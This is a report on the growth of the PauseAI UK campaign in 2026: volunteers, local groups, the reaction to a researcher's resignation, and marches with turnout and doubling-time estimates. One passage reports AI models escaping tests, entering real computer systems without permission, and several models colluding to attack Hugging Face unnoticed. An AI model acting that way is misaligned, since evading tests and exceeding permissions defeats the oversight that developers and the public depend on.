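Miller acknowledged two other drawbacks. Secret donors make a pause look like a fringe idea when the chapter wants people to see it as common sense. The chapter also has to keep refusals secret, because people could otherwise work out the donors by elimination. It therefore cannot tell fundraising advisers whom it has already asked.

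### Volunteers and local groups

In June 2026 Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month working for the chapter behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to an event or take part in an activity when asked. The February march drew about three times as many people, even by PauseAI's own count of 300. Many of the chapter's members had never campaigned for anything before, which Miller thinks makes the protests more interesting to journalists and more appealing to people who are not very political.

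The chapter had mostly kept in touch with these people through a WhatsApp community and an events calendar. Miller said organisers chose by hand whom to invite to an event, usually people who had come to an earlier one. That works for a few dozen regulars in London but would be hard to keep up across the country.

By June the chapter had launched Catalyse, an online platform for volunteering and managing projects. Volunteers use it to find projects, such as local events, research or visits to MPs, that suit their skills, location and free time. They take on tasks, form teams and record their progress, and they can start projects and recruit others to them. Miller hoped people would begin with small actions and move on to larger ones without needing staff to direct them. Global was considering Catalyse for the other chapters too.

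Local groups are meant to spread the work in the same way. The chapter starts one when a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers, and Miller gives each group three main jobs:

- deliver a standard talk about the risks of AI, again and again, to different audiences;
- lobby local politicians, with as many members as possible meeting their own MP, preferably in person;
- advertise protests and organise transport to them.

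The lobbying supports the chapter's national campaigns. In June 2026 these included a new call for an AI liability bill, which would make developers responsible for harm their systems cause. Miller considered the bill the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term.

The Oxford group launched in November 2025. Miller was already studying at the university, which probably made the city an easier place to start than most. Miller thanked a writer on an effective altruism forum for speaking in person to Anneliese Dodds, the MP for Oxford East, about the campaign's concerns. Local groups exist to arrange such meetings, but the Oxford group may not have been involved in this one. PauseAI UK credits volunteers with founding several groups around the country but does not name the groups, so it is hard to tell how many are active.

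PauseAI Germany gives new local groups more direct help. A full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to the city and helps them hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter steps in if its leader leaves. Small groups often collapse when one or two people move away or get busy, as some of PauseAI's early groups did.

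### The goal of 10,000 volunteers

In one of two long-term scenarios for success, Miller imagines PauseAI UK with 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers and enough influence to dominate lobbying on AI. The model is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks with calls from people whose jobs depended on sugar. Every MP would have 20 volunteers in the constituency, who would email the office and attend meetings together. That would take 13,000 people across the 650 constituencies, so 10,000 would provide about 15 each.

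Michaël Trazzi, whose documentary the chapter had shown in Parliament, asked how realistic this was. He guessed that the chapter had five to ten people who gave more than five hours a week. If their number doubled every seven months, the rate Miller had claimed for protest attendance, it would take about six years to reach 10,000.

The wait would be a little shorter using Miller's own figures. The chapter would need nine doublings, or just over five years, if it started from 20 volunteers, and just under four years if it started from the wider circle of 100. Both estimates depend on the number of committed volunteers growing as fast as the crowds at protests, which is doubtful, because it is much easier to persuade someone to march once than to work every month.

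In reply, Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 at about 20 per cent with the chapter's existing funding and staff, and about 50 per cent with ten staff. Miller also relaxed the criteria to count anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests and other events. The deadline was the arrival of transformative AI, meaning systems that change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

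Miller avoided giving a date because the chapter expects most new recruits to join as a result of progress in AI. In Miller's model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming worried about superhuman AI, and these thresholds form a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people pass their threshold, slowly at first and then faster. Other groups already spend heavily on persuading the public, so the chapter concentrates on giving people who are already worried something to do.

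The model makes rapid growth plausible for a while, but if people's thresholds follow a bell curve, growth slows once half the population has passed theirs. It predicts how many people will worry but not how many will give up five hours a month. Miller also based the 20 per cent figure on a level of funding that was due to end that same month. Ten staff would cost several times the £100,000 a year that the chapter was already struggling to raise.

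## The surge in support and the marches of autumn 2026

In June 2026, with its money about to run out, PauseAI UK planned to hold a conference in London within six months and, around the same time, a protest at least twice as large as February's march. Miller reasoned that people sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest, and that organisers could then invite them to the protest too.

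PauseAI's conference, PauseCon, returned to London from 5 to 7 September, with campaigning workshops, a canvassing session and a panel of British politicians on the Monday. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees, only 11 more than the equivalent page for 2025. The day after the conference ended, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and the campaign suddenly got far more attention than a conference could have brought it.

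### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

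Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had been giving much the same warning for years. One likely reason it spread this time is that people had just read about AI systems doing some of what Coxon feared. According to Huamani, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that summer, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several OpenAI models had worked together to escape a secure test and attack Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, without their developers noticing.

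PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, saw an opportunity that might not come again. In a post headed "Crunch Time is Now", Fournes urged people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians, who wanted to talk about AI safety but knew they lacked the technical knowledge. Fournes wanted Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, to announce that Britain would convene a summit on a pause treaty.

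By 12 September more than 70 parliamentarians were already pressing Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). A year earlier, 63 politicians had backed the chapter's letter to Demis Hassabis, but only 36 of them sat at Westminster. The King also told AI leaders that humanity was "anxiously" seeking reassurance about its future, as IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance* (2026) reported.

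### The emergency protest at Downing Street

PauseAI UK held an emergency protest at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to the Wednesday, but uses a stock photograph. The local paper's Tuesday date is more reliable because the paper had pictures of the protesters and an interview with Miller, though both dates could be right if there were two protests.

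Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. Miller told Foot, "And then suddenly last week it has all completely changed." Foot gave no source for the figure and no headcount for the protest. It is also unclear whether the new supporters were in Britain or worldwide.

The new sign-ups were probably spread across the world. Earlier in 2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* put PauseAI's whole community at "thousands" of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. Coxon's posts had a worldwide audience, and tens of thousands of sign-ups would have multiplied that community several times over even if most were outside Britain. Signing up can mean as little as leaving an email address. In June the British chapter had only about 100 people who turned up fairly reliably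 when asked, and nothing published since shows how far that number rose.

Laiba Rehman, one of the protest's organisers, was an astrophysics student who had paused her degree at the University of Leicester to campaign. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how she lost her religious faith, became preoccupied with death and began studying biology in the hope of extending human life. She then came to believe that AI could kill everyone long before she grew old, perhaps within two years. She told the magazine that she cries about it "a few times a week".

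Rehman now writes about AI safety. As a volunteer she has handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns and given public talks, which is much of the work Miller wants local groups to do. She is not hostile to technology and thinks there is still time to change course. Few volunteers can have given up as much as she has, so she is more typical of the chapter's most committed members than of the people who signed up that September.

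### The suspicion of marketing

Some sceptics thought the warnings were a marketing ploy, or part of a contest between the United States and China. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Miller's policy on anonymous donations had taken into account the possibility of a similar ploy by investors.

Miller told Foot that it was "totally understandable" that people suspected a stunt, but that many of the world's leading scientists agreed about the risk. "I wish it was a hoax," he added. Their agreement is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not explain why Coxon spoke out when he did.

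There is better evidence on Coxon's motives. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He had also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to help it sell shares. Hubinger still worked there, so there is more reason to question the motives for his support. But the evidence for that summer's break-outs does not depend on anyone's sincerity, since the companies admitted that their own safeguards had failed.

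The size of the risk is much less certain. Foot wrote of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade, which seems to combine Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's odds. According to IBTimes UK, Hubinger's personal estimate was more than 10 per cent within the next ten years. Miller called 10 per cent "somewhat optimistic" if there is no pause, but expected humanity to survive because people would see the danger and stop.

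Miller also argued that a pause is easier than dealing with climate change, because nobody has to use less energy. Ordinary households would have to give up less, but the burden would fall on a few very rich companies and on governments that see AI as a source of national power, and they can resist more effectively than households can.

### The government's response

On the day of the protest, Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI. She said that without the right guard-rails there were "huge risks to our national security and society", and that ministers were ready to work with other countries.

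This was a marked change of tone from five months earlier, when Liz Kendall had called a pause a double betrayal. Coxon and the break-outs probably did more to cause it than a protest on the same day. Haigh did not promise a pause or the summit that Fournes wanted. In mid-October the House of Commons Library, which briefs MPs, noted that Britain still had no law specifically on AI, although the government had raised the idea of binding controls on the companies with the most powerful models.

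### From the BBC to Downing Street, 21 November

The chapter's largest march took place on Saturday 21 November. The marchers, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street. PauseAI UK organised the march and wanted binding rules on the development of the most advanced models and an international treaty to pause their training, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS.

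In February the chapter had asked chief executives only to support a pause in principle. In November it took its main demand to the prime minister, and this time the press reported it. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The comparison supports the argument that countries can agree to give up a technology, but unlike CFC manufacturers, companies that want superintelligence have no obvious substitute.

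*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report from London by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes placards that called AI the stupidest way to die and played on the London Underground's "mind the gap" warning. Speakers addressed the crowd, but neither CiudadCCS nor the trade site Auton AI News named any of them.

Anadolu Ajansı put the turnout at hundreds and CiudadCCS at about 1,000. In the Auton AI News article *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) also gave about 1,000 and said that PauseAI had described the march as its largest rally to date. The two figures are compatible if the crowd was somewhat under 1,000. The higher figure may well have come from the organisers, since CiudadCCS took its quotation from the marcher second-hand. It shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, because PauseAI's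 count in February was cautious and close to Transformer's. The best estimate is therefore several hundred people, and possibly 1,000.

The march needed about 600 people to meet the June target. The chapter probably met it, and did so without Pull the Plug as a partner. If 1,000 people came, the march easily passed the target, but "hundreds" could also mean fewer than 600.

The conference is harder to judge. The chapter had wanted something more ambitious than its event in the European Parliament, and it got a panel of politicians, but attendance was close to the previous year's. The chapter had also planned to hold the conference and the big protest close together, but they were eleven weeks apart. This gap makes the November turnout better evidence of support in Britain than that of the mock trial in June 2025, which took place the day after a conference. Even if everyone at the 2026 conference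 had come back for the protest, they would have made up only about a tenth of a crowd of 1,000.

### The march of 5 December

Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held the March Against the Machines along the same route. Mills put the turnout in the hundreds. Giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the march. In the Telugu report *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, Kumar (2026) described marchers worried about lost jobs and growing inequality.

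PauseAI UK does not seem to have taken part as an organisation. Mills and Kumar did not name it among the groups there, and Mills mentioned PauseAI only in connection with the November rally. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations and individuals" concerned about AI, so some of the chapter's members may have gone as individuals.

The two groups had marched together in February, but their autumn demands were quite different. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups. It calls for democratic oversight and regulation, and does not mention extinction or a pause. People could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Afterwards there was an assembly to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI.

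By marching separately, PauseAI UK avoided the complaint, common after February, that its message got lost among others, but it also gave up the larger crowd that the alliance was supposed to bring. Nobody has published a reason for the separation, and the separation does not necessarily mean that the groups fell out.

### How fast the protests have grown

Miller claimed in June 2026 that attendance at the chapter's protests had doubled about every seven months. In September he described "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". The known turnouts are few and rough:

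| Protest | Turnout | Difficulty with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, May 2023 | 2 | one session of a four-day plan |
| Parliament Square, October 2023 | under 50 | no exact count |
| Technology department, May 2024 | about 20 | part of an international day of protest |
| Parliament Square, February 2025 | about 20 | Miller did little organising |
| DeepMind, June 2025 | a few dozen | followed a conference |
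| King's Cross, February 2026 | about 300 | joint march with Pull the Plug |
| BBC to Downing Street, November 2026 | hundreds to about 1,000 | no independent exact count |

To find the doubling time, one works out how many times the first crowd must double to reach the second and divides the months between them by that number. From 2 people to 300 is a 150-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 7.2 times is about 150. Those doublings took 33 months, or about 4.6 months each. Other choices give very different answers:

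| From | To | Doublings | Months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, May 2023 | 300, February 2026 | 7.2 | 33 | 4.6 |
| 50, October 2023 | 300, February 2026 | 2.6 | 28 | 10.8 |
| 20, February 2025 | 300, February 2026 | 3.9 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 300, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 | 1.7 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 150, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 | 2.7 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 300, February 2026 | 600, November 2026 | 1.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

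Miller's seven months is within this range, and several of the calculations give faster growth. But the fast results often depend on a very small starting point. If five people had turned up in May 2023 instead of two, the first result would rise from 4.6 months to 5.6. The 150 in the table is half of February's crowd, assuming PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers. Miller thinks 150 is too low because many people came for both.

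When Michaël Trazzi questioned the claim in June, Miller conceded that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously. He agreed that February's 300 might overstate the trend because it was a joint march, but said that sign-ups for PauseAI alone had risen similarly. His main point was that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up.

Attendance is growing, but not steadily. It was flat between May 2024 and February 2025, and nearly all the growth came after Miller began spending most of his time on the chapter. Miller links growth both to progress in AI and to the work of organising. AI was advancing and the chapter was working harder over the same months, so it is impossible to tell from turnout alone how much each contributed.

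At one doubling every seven months, the 300 marchers of February would have become a little over 700 by late November. If 1,000 came, the most widely read warning in the campaign's history and the summer's break-outs together added perhaps 300 marchers beyond that trend.

In the second of Miller's long-term scenarios, protests keep doubling until an AI disaster short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a pause. Trazzi put the chance of this at about 0.5 per cent, by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that the doubling continues, a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster and a 10 per cent chance that the government responds. Miller objected that the last two chances are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. Miller also put the chance of the disaster at 30 per cent.

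Without a disaster, going from 1,000 marchers to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at Miller's rate. A disaster that killed people might draw far more marchers than Coxon's posts did, but the chapter has so far seen nothing close to the increase in the scenario.
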